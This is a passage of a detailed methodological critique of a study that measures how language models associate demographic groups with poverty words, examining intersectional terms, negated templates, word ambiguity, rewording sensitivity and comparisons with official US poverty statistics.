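Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found something similar in eight newer models. They asked each model to predict how groups of Americans had answered Pew Research Center surveys, and compared its errors for people with two identities, such as Black Republicans, with its errors for each identity alone. With GPT-4o-mini, the errors for the pair were closer to those for one identity than to the sum of both in 78.4 percent of cases. Because of noise, a model that combined the two perfectly would still score about 40 percent on this measure, and one that ignored an identity would score about 84 percent. The errors for pairs were typically 0.59 times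 as large as the sum predicted.

The models in that study were especially likely to drop race and religion, whereas gender hardly matters in Falcon's results for "Indigenous woman". One identity tends to dominate in both studies, but not the same one. Unlike the models' answers, those of real survey respondents came close to the sum of both identities' effects.

#### Why the extremes are misleading

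With 768 triples and only eight race terms, the highest PAR among the triples will usually exceed the highest among the race terms, even if combining identities has no systematic effect. Suppose every PAR came at random from the same bell curve, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The highest of eight values would be about 0.71 on average, and the highest of 768 would be about 0.85. Similarly, the lowest of 768 would usually be below the lowest of eight.

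These numbers are only an illustration, because PARs for related terms are not independent, but they show why comparing maximums is unfair. A fairer test would choose the combinations in advance, or compare every combination with the value predicted from its parts.

Even with this advantage, the triples are not much more extreme. The highest triple is 0.042 above the highest race term in Falcon and 0.024 above it in Llama 2. Llama 2's lowest triple has a PAR of 0.384, well above the 0.270 for "White" alone, so its 768 triples span a narrower range (0.501) than its eight race terms (0.591).

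#### Evidence for amplification

Some results support the claim that disadvantages stack. In GPT-2, "divorced Indigenous girl" has a PAR of 0.760, while none of its parts is above 0.668. However, the combined effect is no larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The best case for the stronger claim is "single mother", with a PAR of 0.871 in Llama 2. The study does not give a PAR for "Single" in that model, but it can be at most 0.765, the PAR for "Divorced", which is the highest of any marital status. Even at 0.765, the additive prediction would be only 0.85. In Falcon, "single mother" has a PAR of 0.850, which matches the prediction only if the PAR for "mother" is as high as that for "woman", the highest of any gender term. "Single mother" probably scores this high because it is a set phrase, common in writing about poverty and welfare, so it has associations beyond those of "single"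 and "mother".

Studies of other models and outcomes also find a few interactions. Magee and colleagues compared the tone of text about 252 combinations of gender, religion and disability in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Only 19 scored lower than each of their single categories, and two of those, "a blind Hindu woman" and "a deaf Hindu woman", also scored lower than every pair of their categories. The single categories predicted most of the other results well. In a follow-up test that changed only the identities in a description, Rahul and colleagues found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of 13 models.

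*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of the explanations that models give to science and engineering students, reports that disadvantage accumulates across caste or race, income, type of college and disability. The audit added gender, income, caste and disability to the student's profile one at a time. A growing total shows that the effects accumulate, but not that they amplify one another, because the total would also grow if the effects were separate and simply added together.

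### What happens when the sentence gives only a name?

Arzaghi and colleagues also tested 88 first names, 22 each for White men, White women, non-White men and non-White women. They first asked the models to infer gender and race from each name, without examples.

| | Falcon | Llama 2 | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for gender | 98.9% | 100% | 70.5% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy for race | 73.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

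If the task was only to say whether a name is White, a model that always gave the same answer would be right 50 percent of the time, because half of the names are White. GPT-2 and BERT did no better than this on race.

The researchers then put the names into the templates as target terms. The next table compares the resulting PARs with the averages for explicit labels such as "White men" and "Arab moms".

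| Group | Falcon, label | Falcon, name | Llama 2, label | Llama 2, name | GPT-2, label | GPT-2, name | BERT, label | BERT, name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.394 | 0.429 | 0.553 | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.441 |
| White women | 0.404 | 0.438 | 0.462 | 0.413 | 0.586 | 0.458 | 0.459 | 0.441 |
| Non-White men | 0.603 | 0.478 | 0.589 | 0.463 | 0.602 | 0.462 | 0.457 | 0.438 |
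| Non-White women | 0.677 | 0.524 | 0.665 | 0.510 | 0.630 | 0.508 | 0.460 | 0.433 |

Names produce much smaller gaps than labels in Falcon and Llama 2. Between White men and non-White women, Falcon's gap is 0.336 with labels and 0.088 with names, and Llama 2's gap falls from 0.271 to 0.081. GPT-2's gap shrinks less, from 0.077 to 0.056.

The models' uncertainty about race when they only have a name could explain at most part of why the gap is smaller for names than for labels. If Falcon treated each name as the race it guessed, and guessed correctly 73.7 percent of the time, the gap between White and non-White men would shrink from 0.262 to about 0.124. The actual gap for names is only 0.042. Llama 2 identified the gender of every name correctly, yet White women's names have a slightly lower PAR than White men's, the reverse of the pattern for labels. A model can evidently recognise a group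 from a name without applying the association it makes with the group's label.

A newer model, GPT-4o-mini, shows a similar difference. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, it invented profiles for people described by race or identified only by name. When given their race, it placed 38 percent of Hispanic people and no White people in the lower class. When given only names, the gap nearly disappeared because the share of people with White names placed in the lower class rose to 44 percent, compared with 46 percent of those with Hispanic names.

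Names can also suggest religion, nationality and age, as Arzaghi and colleagues point out. GPT-4o-mini made 80 percent of the people with White names Jewish, so the researchers' list may have included many names that are common among Jews.

The names do provide some evidence for amplification. In all three autoregressive models, White women's and White men's names have nearly the same PAR, but non-White women's names have a PAR 0.046 or 0.047 higher than non-White men's names, which makes the odds of a poverty word about 1.2 times as high. The labels show no such difference between races.

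The gap may partly reflect the choice of names. The list of non-White women's names includes "Asia" and "Kenya", and a sentence about how people see Kenya's financial status could easily be about the country. If these two names had PARs of 0.75 in Falcon and the other 20 averaged the same as non-White men's names, the two would explain about half of the gap. Publishing a PAR for each name would show whether the rest comes from names like "Keisha".

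## How much does the number depend on wording and averaging?

A PAR for a group such as "women" combines 18 status words and 843 templates into one number. Some templates reverse the meaning of the others, and some of the status words have little to do with money. Averaging can hide both problems, along with any differences between the results for individual sentences.

### Templates that reverse the claim

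Of the 843 templates, 150 replace "often" with "not often", "never" or "rarely". If a model links women to poverty and accounts for the change in wording, it should assign "poor" a lower probability after "women are never seen as" than after "women are often seen as".

Suppose that a model reverses its predictions completely, so that a group's PAR in the negated templates is 1 minus its PAR in the other 693. If $p$ is the PAR in those 693 templates, the average is

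$$\frac{693\,p+150\,(1-p)}{843}\approx 0.178+0.644\,p$$

If $p$ is 0.8 for women and 0.5 for men, the averages are 0.69 and 0.50, so the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.19. A model that ignores negation has the same PAR in every template, so its gap stays at 0.30. The model that handles negation correctly looks about a third less biased, even though both models make the same association.

BERT seems to ignore most negation. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted words such as "not" into factual fill-in-the-blank sentences. On their largest set, with 20,006 facts, the smaller BERT's top answer stayed the same 52 percent of the time. The larger BERT gave "fly" a slightly higher probability after "Birds cannot" than after "Birds can".

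Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, found a similar problem in a bias test. They negated sentences about gender from CrowS-Pairs, turning claims like "Women are weak" into "Women aren't weak", and scored both versions with RoBERTa. The average bias score fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and the scores of the original and negated items correlated at 0.87. The averages have margins of error above 0.3, but the high correlation suggests that the scores depended mainly on something other than the claim.

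Autoregressive models respond to negation, but often too weakly. *This is not a Dataset* (2023) tested the largest open models of the Falcon and Llama 2 era on about 400,000 true and false sentences, and found that they classified affirmative sentences well but struggled with negative ones. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on probabilities by giving six open models, including Llama 3.1, pairs of openings such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Adding the negation shifted the relative probability of two candidate answers in the right direction in 95 to 98 percent of pairs, but the correct answer to the negated version was the more likely of the two in only 45 to 58 percent.

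Llama 2's highest PAR, 0.885 for "divorced Indigenous mother", is also too high for the association to have reversed completely in the negated templates. If this is a plain average over all 843 templates, the negated ones must average at least 0.35, even if every other template has a PAR of 1. If the others average a more realistic 0.95, the negated ones average 0.58, which still leans towards poverty.

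Negation does not necessarily change the gap between groups. If "never" lowers the log-odds of a poverty word equally for women and men, the gap in log-odds stays the same. It reverses only if naming women has the opposite effect after "never". Each negated template has a counterpart with "often", so the existing data could show which happens. If women had the higher PAR in both versions, the model would be linking women to poverty words regardless of the sentence's meaning.

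Current models still make mistakes with negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 52 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40 percent of the time. Models were more likely to repeat answers they had been more confident in. Negation may therefore reverse the strongest associations least.

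Model size may also affect how much negated templates shrink the gaps. *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2023) found that larger models adjusted their word probabilities better after quantifiers like "few". If the same is true of "rarely", the negated templates shrink Falcon's gaps more than those of the much smaller GPT-2, and the true difference between the two models is larger than the published one. Negation cannot explain BERT's flat PARs, because negated templates don't shrink the gaps of a model that is insensitive to negation.

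### Status words with other meanings

Several status words are ambiguous. "Broke" is usually the past tense of "break", "loaded" can describe a question, and "cheap" can mean stingy. Others, such as "miserable" and "successful", don't necessarily indicate how much money someone has. A phrase such as "in terms of financial stability" helps to rule out the unwanted senses, but the shortened templates don't include one.

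One common word can dominate the PAR because the formula adds up probabilities. In this invented example, two groups differ only in how probable "successful" is:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine poverty words | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| "Successful" | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Other eight wealth words | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| PAR | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| PAR without "successful" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

According to the PAR, the model associates group B more with poverty, but the whole difference comes from group A's reputation for success. Comparing each group with a neutral term such as "these people" would not fix this, because that corrects for how common "successful" is in general, and here the word's probability depends on the group.

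Word frequency affects such tests. Pikuliak and colleagues found that RoBERTa's preference for the stereotypical word in StereoSet correlated with that word's frequency relative to its opposite in Google Books, at 0.41 for gender, 0.36 for race and 0.28 for profession. The choice of words can also introduce bias, as Antoniak and Mimno argued in a paper that van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, set out to reproduce.

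The PAR includes words for both poverty and wealth, which gives it some protection against the distortion a one-sided word list can cause. In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025) found that the larger RoBERTa had a bias score of −1.00, which favours women, when the list had only positive words for serenity, such as "calm". After they added the opposites and reversed their sign, the score was −0.08. A model may link women to emotional words in general, and a list of only positive ones would make this look like a favourable stereotype.

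Testers could leave out each status word in turn and see how much the PAR changes. They could also calculate how much naming a group changes the log probability of each word and average these changes within each list. That would give every word equal weight, so "successful" could no longer dominate, but "beggars" would count as much as "poor" even in sentences where it hardly fits. Publishing the results for each word would let readers see whether a group's PAR comes from words about money.

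### Evidence that single sentences lean strongly

The EquiLexi Score gives a clue about how much the sentences disagree. For neutral terms, as for gender terms, the reported scores are lower than the published averages imply:

| Model | PAR | Coherence | Implied EquiLexi Score | Reported EquiLexi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 0.596 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.396 |
| Llama 2 | 0.602 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.413 |
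| GPT-2 | 0.598 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| BERT | 0.457 | 0.862 | 0.79 | 0.740 |

Arzaghi and colleagues suggest that the EquiLexi Score and the PAR give different impressions because the EquiLexi Score is "a normalized score". Normalization does not explain the discrepancy, since the formula gives only one EquiLexi Score for a given PAR and coherence score.

Falcon's average PAR and EquiLexi Score for neutral sentences would be consistent if the score was calculated for each sentence and then averaged, because strong leanings in opposite directions cancel out in the average PAR but not in the average score. When coherence is close to 1, a sentence's EquiLexi Score is about $1-2\,|\mathrm{PAR}-0.5|$, so Falcon's score of 0.396 would mean that the PAR of a neutral sentence differs from 0.5 by 0.30 on average. For example, both published figures would result if about two thirds of the sentences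 had a PAR of 0.80 and the rest had 0.20. These sentences name no social group, so the variation would have to come from the templates or from differences between neutral terms such as "they" and "those communities".

This is an inference that needs checking against the code. The researchers might instead have calculated a ratio for each pair of status words, such as "broke" and "wealthy", and averaged those. The strong leanings could then come from the words rather than the sentences. Running the code on the neutral terms and saving the PAR of every sentence would settle the question.

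If the inference is correct, the EquiLexi Score counts sensitivity to wording as bias. A model that leaned towards poverty in half the templates and towards wealth in the other half would score poorly, even if it treated every group identically.

The average PAR also depends on how the templates are combined. Suppose the 18 status words have a total probability of 0.2 in one template, where the PAR is 0.3, and 0.001 in another, where it is 0.9. Averaging the two ratios gives 0.6. Adding up the probabilities across both templates before dividing gives 0.30, because the second template adds so little to the totals. The paper does not state which method it uses. If it averages the ratios, templates in which the status words barely fit count as much as those in which they are natural endings.

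### How much rewording changes other bias scores

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier bias tests while keeping their meaning similar. One test uses the template "[target] is [attribute]" to measure whether RoBERTa links personality traits more strongly with men or women, after correcting for how common the gender words are.

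| Template | Positive traits linked more with men | Negative traits linked more with men |
|---|---|---|
| "[target] is [attribute]" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "[target] was [attribute]" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "[target] can be described as [attribute]" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

Changing "is" to "was" reverses the conclusion about which gender the model associates with most traits. In a sentiment test with seven original templates, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the result. Nine of these made a significant difference in favour of men non-significant, and only one reversed it to favour women.

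Similar templates can also rank words differently by bias. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, compared templates meant to add no meaning, such as "This is the ___". They measured BERT's gender bias on 20 random sets of professions and checked whether the templates ranked the sets in the same order. The correlations were often weak, and the one between "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" was slightly negative. That test compared vectors for whole sentences. Using only the vector of the word of interest made the rankings more consistent, so the result does not transfer directly to a test based on probabilities.

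In newer studies, rewording usually changes the size of a bias more than its direction. *BiAxisBias* (2026) gave eight models five equivalent wordings of the same task. Each model's bias score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same. Part of the variation was due to chance, since repeating the same prompt three times changed the result for 6.3 percent of items, compared with 10.5 percent when using three different wordings. The PAR avoids this chance variation because it uses the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers.

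*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) examined how six models' recommendations in moral dilemmas changed when the models were told a person's identity. The recommendations shifted against the person far more often than in their favour under all four wordings tested, though the size of the difference varied. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated places on topics such as intelligence. It gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality under every rewording except a reversed rating scale. The reversed scale also raised its refusal rate on intelligence from 10 to 61 percent when the prompt identified places by coordinates.

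These results suggest that the PAR's ordering of clearly separated groups is more reliable than the exact gaps between them. The earlier results for masked models show that even the order can change when the differences are small.

### Do 843 templates solve the problem?

Arzaghi and colleagues argue that averaging over all the templates can minimise errors due to wording, although they accept that such errors may still affect their findings. The argument has some force, because Seshadri and colleagues criticise tests that rely on a handful of sentences, and a single odd sentence can hardly change an average over 843.

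But averaging only removes errors that differ from sentence to sentence. If most templates describe how others see a group, as in "are often seen as", the average will reflect reputation however many variants there are. The averages are also less precise than 843 independent templates would give, because all 843 come from the same 50 originals. If Falcon's PARs for neutral sentences are 0.30 away from 0.5 on average, their standard deviation is at least 0.29. With 843 independent sentences, the standard error of the average would be about 0.01 and the 95 percent confidence interval about ±0.02. With 50, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the interval about ±0.08.

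Comparisons between groups should be more precise, because every group appears in the same templates. If a template raises the PAR of women and men equally, the gap between them doesn't change. The gap's uncertainty depends on how much it varies between templates, which the paper does not report. The paper also gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for any PAR. Falcon's gap of 0.591 between "Indigenous" and "White" is probably too large to be an accident of wording, but GPT-2's gap of 0.034 between female and male terms could easily be one.

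Some of the paper's numbers also contradict each other. Falcon's overall EquiLexi Score is 0.366 in the text but 0.389 in the table. The text also calls GPT-2's score the highest, although BERT's is much higher in the table. Falcon's PAR for "common-law White man" is 0.238 in two tables and 0.298 in a third.

Three other Falcon values look like copying errors. One table gives 0.311 for "married Indigenous boy", 0.740 for "divorced White girl" and 0.238 for "married White boy", but the differences printed beside them imply values of about 0.575, 0.557 and 0.264. Another table lists the same three printed numbers, in the same order, for different terms. None of these errors affects the main ordering of groups, but they are another reason not to rely on small differences.

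### Separating the effect of the group from the effect of the wording

Shrestha and colleagues account for template variation with a mixed-effects model. They tested seven masked language models for links between gender and personality traits, using six templates and 94 pairs of gendered words. The mixed-effects model estimates the effect of gender while letting each template and trait word have its own baseline score. The method also gives more weight to sentences that the language model rates as more probable, so awkward sentences count for less.

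They report how much of the variation in scores gender explains, with a confidence interval from 1,000 simulated repetitions. They treat the model as unbiased if gender explains less than 1 percent, even when the difference is statistically significant. When they reanalysed an earlier test of 104 nouns, they found a similar bias in favour of men, but gender explained only 6 percent of the variation.

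Their results also show the limits of the method. In the larger BERT, templates containing the word "personality" gave a bias score of 0.07 for empathy, while the other templates gave 2.49. The combined score was 0.99, which describes neither set well. Giving each template its own baseline does not solve this, because the effect of gender differs between templates.

A version for the PAR could allow for both kinds of variation. For target term $t$ in a template derived from original sentence $k$, it would be

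$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{PAR}_{tk}}{1-\mathrm{PAR}_{tk}}=\mu+\beta_t+u_k+v_{tk}+\varepsilon$$

$\mu$ is the overall level, $\beta_t$ is the average effect of the target term, $u_k$ is the general lean of the original sentence, $v_{tk}$ is the extra effect of the term in that sentence, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation between variants. If $v_{tk}$ varied a lot, the confidence interval for $\beta_t$ would be wide, as it should be when a group's association with poverty depends on the sentence. The negated templates would need a separate analysis because negation should reverse the effect.

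A simpler option is to repeat the calculation on random subsets of the data. Liu and Hou did this with 80 percent of the items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but they reported the average, which hides how much the results varied. For the PAR, testers should sample from the 50 original sentences, keeping or dropping each one with all its variants. Dropping individual variants would make the result look more stable than it is, because near-copies would remain.

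Statistics cannot show whether the templates resemble ordinary language. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how clearly models' internal representations distinguish demographic groups, first with templates and then with more natural paraphrases. With the paraphrases, the groups were still easy to tell apart, but the measured separation fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The regular wording of templates can therefore exaggerate a real effect.

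*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) used 12,000 Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. Three native speakers had to agree that a post contained a stereotype about gender, race or religion. Six older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, then chose ten times between the stereotype and an alternative with a different group. For race and religion, the rest of the sentence stayed the same, so the test combined natural language with a matched comparison.

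Sun's score measures how far the ten choices are from an even split. It is 0 for five choices each way and 1 if all ten are the same, whether or not they favour the stereotype. Random choices would score 0.246 on average, because ten coin tosses usually don't split evenly. The six models averaged 0.247 for gender in English, almost exactly the same as random choices. Sun's score, like the EquiLexi Score, ignores direction, so opposite leanings add up instead of cancelling out.

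Sun did not test associations with poverty, but the same approach would work for the PAR. A tester could collect posts that describe someone's finances, change only the group named in each post, and compare the probabilities of the poverty and wealth words. Recording which group has the higher PAR in each post would avoid the problem with Sun's score.

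## Does a high ratio show prejudice or knowledge of who is poor?

Falcon's PAR is 0.825 for "Indigenous" and 0.234 for "White". Indigenous people in the United States are more likely to be poor than White people, so the gap could come from prejudice in the training text, accurate information about incomes, or both. Whether the gap counts as bias depends on what an unbiased model would do, and researchers have at least three answers.

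### Three standards for an unbiased model

A model meets the balance standard if it gives poverty words and wealth words the same probability, so that every PAR is 0.5. Arzaghi and colleagues define their ideal model this way. The standard can be applied without first deciding which groups are disadvantaged, and it identifies a model that portrays everyone as poor, which a comparison between groups would miss.

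The parity standard requires every group to have the same PAR as neutral terms such as "they". This is close to what Gallegos and colleagues call invariance, where the output stays the same when one group replaces another. The argument for it is that "women are often seen as ..." contains no information about anyone's finances, so the group's name shouldn't change the prediction. It needs no outside statistics, and the comparison with neutral terms cancels much of the effect of the word lists.

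Under the accuracy standard, PARs differ between groups in line with real differences in their finances. Gallegos and colleagues define a version called replicated distributions:

$$P_{\hat{Y}}(w\mid G)=P_{\mathcal{D}}(w\mid G)$$

Under an accuracy standard, the probability of a word $w$ in the model's output about group $G$ must equal its probability in a reference dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The argument for this standard is that people use language models to learn about the world, and a model that did not associate Indigenous people with poverty would be missing something true and important. But whether the standard is a good one depends on the dataset. If $\mathcal{D}$ were a collection of racist pamphlets, a model could meet the standard by copying them.

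The three standards give different results for Asian people. In 2025, 7.7 percent of Asian people in the United States were poor, compared with 10.2 percent of the whole population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Falcon's PAR for "Asian" is 0.493, while Llama 2's is close to its neutral level of 0.602.

| Standard | Falcon, "Asian" | Llama 2, "Asian" |
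|---|---|---|
| Balance | Almost unbiased | Leans towards poverty |
| Parity | Leans towards wealth | Almost unbiased |
| Accuracy, relative to the whole population | Leans the right way | Should be lower |

Falcon is less accurate when Asian people are compared with White people, whose poverty rate of 7.5 percent is nearly the same. Its odds of a poverty word are 3.2 times as high for "Asian" as for "White".

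### Do the PARs follow official poverty rates?

The official US poverty measure compares a family's cash income before tax with a threshold that depends on who is in the family (Bijou and Shrider, 2026, *Poverty in the United States*, Census Bureau). The table lists the 2025 poverty rates beside Falcon's PARs for the closest target terms.

| Group in the statistics | Poverty rate | Closest target term | Falcon's PAR |
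|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 10.2% | Neutral terms | 0.596 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 7.5% | "White" | 0.234 |
| Asian | 7.7% | "Asian" | 0.493 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 16.7% | "Indigenous" | 0.825 |
| Men | 9.2% | Male terms | 0.527 |
| Women | 11.1% | Female terms | 0.677 |
| Married-couple families | 4.1% | "Married" | 0.349 |
| People living alone or only with non-relatives | 19.0% | "Single" | 0.676 |
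| Families headed by a woman with no spouse present | 20.0% | "Single mother" | 0.850 |

Within race, gender and household type, groups rank in the same order by ratio as by poverty rate. In Falcon, "Black" and "Latino" come after "Indigenous", and their poverty rates are also high, at 17.3 percent for Black people and 13.9 percent for Hispanic people. The Black rate is slightly above the Indigenous rate, but the Indigenous rate has a margin of error of 2.6 points, so it's unclear from the official figures which is higher. "Multi-ethnic" is close to neutral in Falcon, which also fits, because people of two or more races have a poverty rate of 11.5 percent, close to the national average.

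The agreement does not hold across categories. Married-couple families have the lowest poverty rate in the table, yet "White" has a much lower PAR than "Married". People who live alone are poor more often than Indigenous people, but "Single" has the lower PAR. "Single" corresponds only loosely to living alone, since many single people live with relatives. Still, Falcon seems to link poverty to race more strongly, relative to household type, than the official rates do.

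GPT-2 follows the official figures less well. Its race term with the highest PAR is "Mixed-race", although people of two or more races are poor much less often than Black people. BERT's PARs are almost identical for every group, which is nearly perfect under the parity standard but wrong under the accuracy standard, because poverty rates differ between groups.

The size of the gaps is harder to judge, because the PAR compares poverty with wealth, whereas a poverty rate compares poor people with everyone else. If a model's odds exactly matched the numbers of poor and rich people in groups $A$ and $B$, the ratio between the groups' odds would be

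$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B}=\frac{\text{poor}_A}{\text{poor}_B}\times\frac{\text{rich}_B}{\text{rich}_A}$$

where "poor" and "rich" are the shares of each group that are poor and rich. In Falcon, the ratio for "Indigenous" and "White" is about 15. Indigenous people are 2.2 times as likely to be poor, so White people would have to be about seven times as likely to be rich. For "Asian" and "White", the poverty rates account for almost none of the 3.2, and White people would have to be about three times as likely to be rich. The nearly equal poverty rates give no reason to expect that.

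We cannot use poverty statistics to test these implied differences in wealth, because the official measure counts income but not savings or property, and no official threshold defines who is rich. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances would be a better source for the wealth words because it records what households own and owe. Researchers would still have to choose a threshold for being rich, and if it were high enough, even a sevenfold difference might be accurate.

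#### Which country, year and measure?

The accuracy standard also requires choosing a population. English text comes from many countries, and "Indigenous people" covers groups in Canada and Australia as well as the United States. *Type B Reflexivization as an Unambiguous Testbed for Multilingual Multi-Task Gender Bias* (2020) compared models' gender associations in Danish, Swedish, Russian and Chinese with labour statistics. The associations generally fitted each country's own statistics better than American ones, although the Chinese comparison covered only ten occupations. The choice of figures is less obvious for a model trained on English. The official US rates are also not broken down by religion, so they cannot show whether the gap between "Muslim" and "Jewish" is accurate.

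Training text can also be out of date. In 1966, 28.5 percent of Americans aged 65 and over were poor, compared with 9.8 percent in 2025. A model that learned about "grandmothers" from older books might link them to poverty for reasons that were once sound. But whether older people are unusually poor today depends partly on the definition of poverty. The newer Supplemental Poverty Measure, which subtracts medical costs and counts benefits such as food assistance, puts their 2025 rate at 15.4 percent, well above the 12.3 percent it gives for adults aged 18 to 64.

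How poverty is defined also affects the gender gap. The official measure pools a family's income, so it counts a husband and wife as either both poor or both not poor, however unequal their earnings. The 1.9-point difference between women and men is therefore weak evidence of who earns or controls the money in a marriage.

### Why a PAR of 0.8 is not a poverty rate

A PAR of 0.8 is a share of word probability, not an estimate that 80 percent of the group is poor. No group in the table has a poverty rate above 20 percent, so most members of even the poorest groups are not poor.

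A model can have a high PAR even if its descriptions are accurate. Suppose that 17 of every 100 people in a group are poor, 3 are rich and 80 are neither. If a model accurately described each of these 100 people, it would use poverty words 17 times and wealth words 3 times, so its PAR would be 17/20 = 0.85. Another group with 8 poor and 2 rich people per 100 has less than half the poverty rate, but its PAR would still be 0.80 because the ratio leaves out everyone who is neither poor nor rich.

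The word "often" in the templates weakens the connection further because it doesn't imply any particular share of a group. "Indigenous people are often poor" could be a fair description of a group with a poverty rate of 17 percent, especially next to a group with a rate of 7 percent.

### Reporting a stereotype or applying it

Many of the templates, such as "[target] are often seen as [status word]", concern a group's reputation. In a country where people wrongly believed that most immigrants were poor, "immigrants are often seen as poor" would be true, and a model that gave "poor" a high probability in that template would accurately reflect the stereotype.

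For these templates, surveys of what people believe are a better reference than poverty rates. If two groups were equally poor but only one had a reputation for it, an accurate model should have different PARs for them. Reputation might explain Falcon's gap between "Asian" and "White", if English writers call White people rich more often than they call Asian people rich.

Different texts can contain the same association between race and poverty. Given Arzaghi and colleagues' opening about rich White people and poor Black people, Llama 2 described the racial wealth gap as a longstanding problem, while GPT-2 mentioned an "old racist stereotype" which, oddly, was that White people are lazy. Critics of inequality and people who look down on the poor both put "Black" and "poor" in the same sentence, and the PAR does not separate their influence.

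A tester could separate reputation from judgement by changing the sentence. "Women are often seen as ..." is about reputation, "Most women are ..." makes a claim about the group, and "My neighbour is a woman, and she is ..." describes one person. A model with a large gender gap in the first sentence and almost none in the last would be reproducing a reputation without applying it to individuals. The existing templates allow only a partial version of this test, because even "often see themselves as" is about opinion. The smaller gaps for first names don't show whether a model applies reputations to individuals either, because those tests used the same templates.

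Reporting a stereotype can still do harm. A chatbot that kept telling users that a group is "often seen as poor", without saying whether this is fair, would help to perpetuate the idea. Gallegos and colleagues define stereotypes as negative and "generally immutable" abstractions about a group. By this definition, even a generalisation with some statistical basis can be a stereotype if the text presents it as an inherent trait of the group.

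### Does text exaggerate the differences?

Writers don't mention everyone's finances equally often. An article may mention an Indigenous family's money because the family is poor, but leave it out if the family has an average income. *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) states the opposite assumption, that the gender bias in a body of text reflects the real distribution. This assumption makes it easy to check a measure of bias against official statistics, but it rules out any exaggeration of real differences in the text.

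Writers can have a large effect on the ratio by choosing whose finances to mention. Suppose that 17 percent of group A is poor and 5 percent is rich, while 8 percent of group B is poor and 10 percent is rich. Suppose also that writers mention a person's finances three times as often when they fit the group's reputation, which is poverty for A and wealth for B.

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio between the odds |
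|---|---|---|---|
| PAR if writers mention everyone equally | 0.77 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| PAR with selective mention | 0.91 | 0.21 | 38 |

The ratio between the groups' odds becomes nine times as large, even though everything the writers say is true. The ratio would shrink instead if they preferred to write about exceptions, such as a poor boy from a rich neighbourhood, so we need evidence to tell whether writers' choices raise or lower it.

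*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender associations of occupations in word embeddings with the actual proportions of women and men in each job, and with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job is. The ratings explained 66 percent of the variation in the associations, and the actual proportions explained 41 percent. So the embeddings matched stereotypes about jobs more closely than they matched who does them. The result is about gender and work, but it is a reason to doubt that associations with poverty simply mirror incomes.

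### Comparisons with labour statistics

Occupations suit this kind of check better than wealth does, because official surveys count who does each job. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender associations of occupation words with US figures on the percentage of women in each occupation, and partly on that basis called some associations "veridical". *The Birth of Bias* (2022) later used the same labour statistics to study gender bias in a language model.

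Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, ran a similar comparison on the small version of GPT-2, the size used in the PAR study. They had it complete sentences such as "The Black woman works as a ..." 7,000 times for each combination of identities. Including prompts that used names, they collected 396,000 completions. They matched 44 of the 50 most frequent jobs in the completions to job titles in 2019 US data, then compared the proportions of each gender and ethnicity in the two sources.

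For most jobs, GPT-2 reproduced the skew in the real workforce. Where it deviated, it tended to be closer to an equal split between women and men. This is evidence that language models don't always exaggerate real skews. But Kirk and colleagues had prompted GPT-2 equally often for every group, so they scaled its predictions by each group's real share of the workforce before making the comparison. The group sizes therefore come from the official data, and the comparison tests only how GPT-2 distributes each group among jobs.

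GPT-2's completions were also more stereotypical about women than about men. Eight jobs made up half of its completions for "woman", compared with 16 for "man", and more than 90 percent of the completions with "prostitute" were about women. These averages can hide the difference, because a model can get the proportion of women in many jobs roughly right and still give women a narrower range of jobs than men.

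GPT-2's PAR results also do not exaggerate the differences in poverty rates. Its odds of a poverty word are 1.15 times as high for female terms as for male terms, while women are 1.2 times as likely as men to be poor. For "Indigenous" and "White", its odds differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is less than the difference in poverty rates alone. Under the accuracy standard, GPT-2 may understate the racial gap while Falcon may overstate it. Comparisons with statistics cannot answer the question Kirk and colleagues raise about whether models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them.

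### When treating groups alike is a mistake

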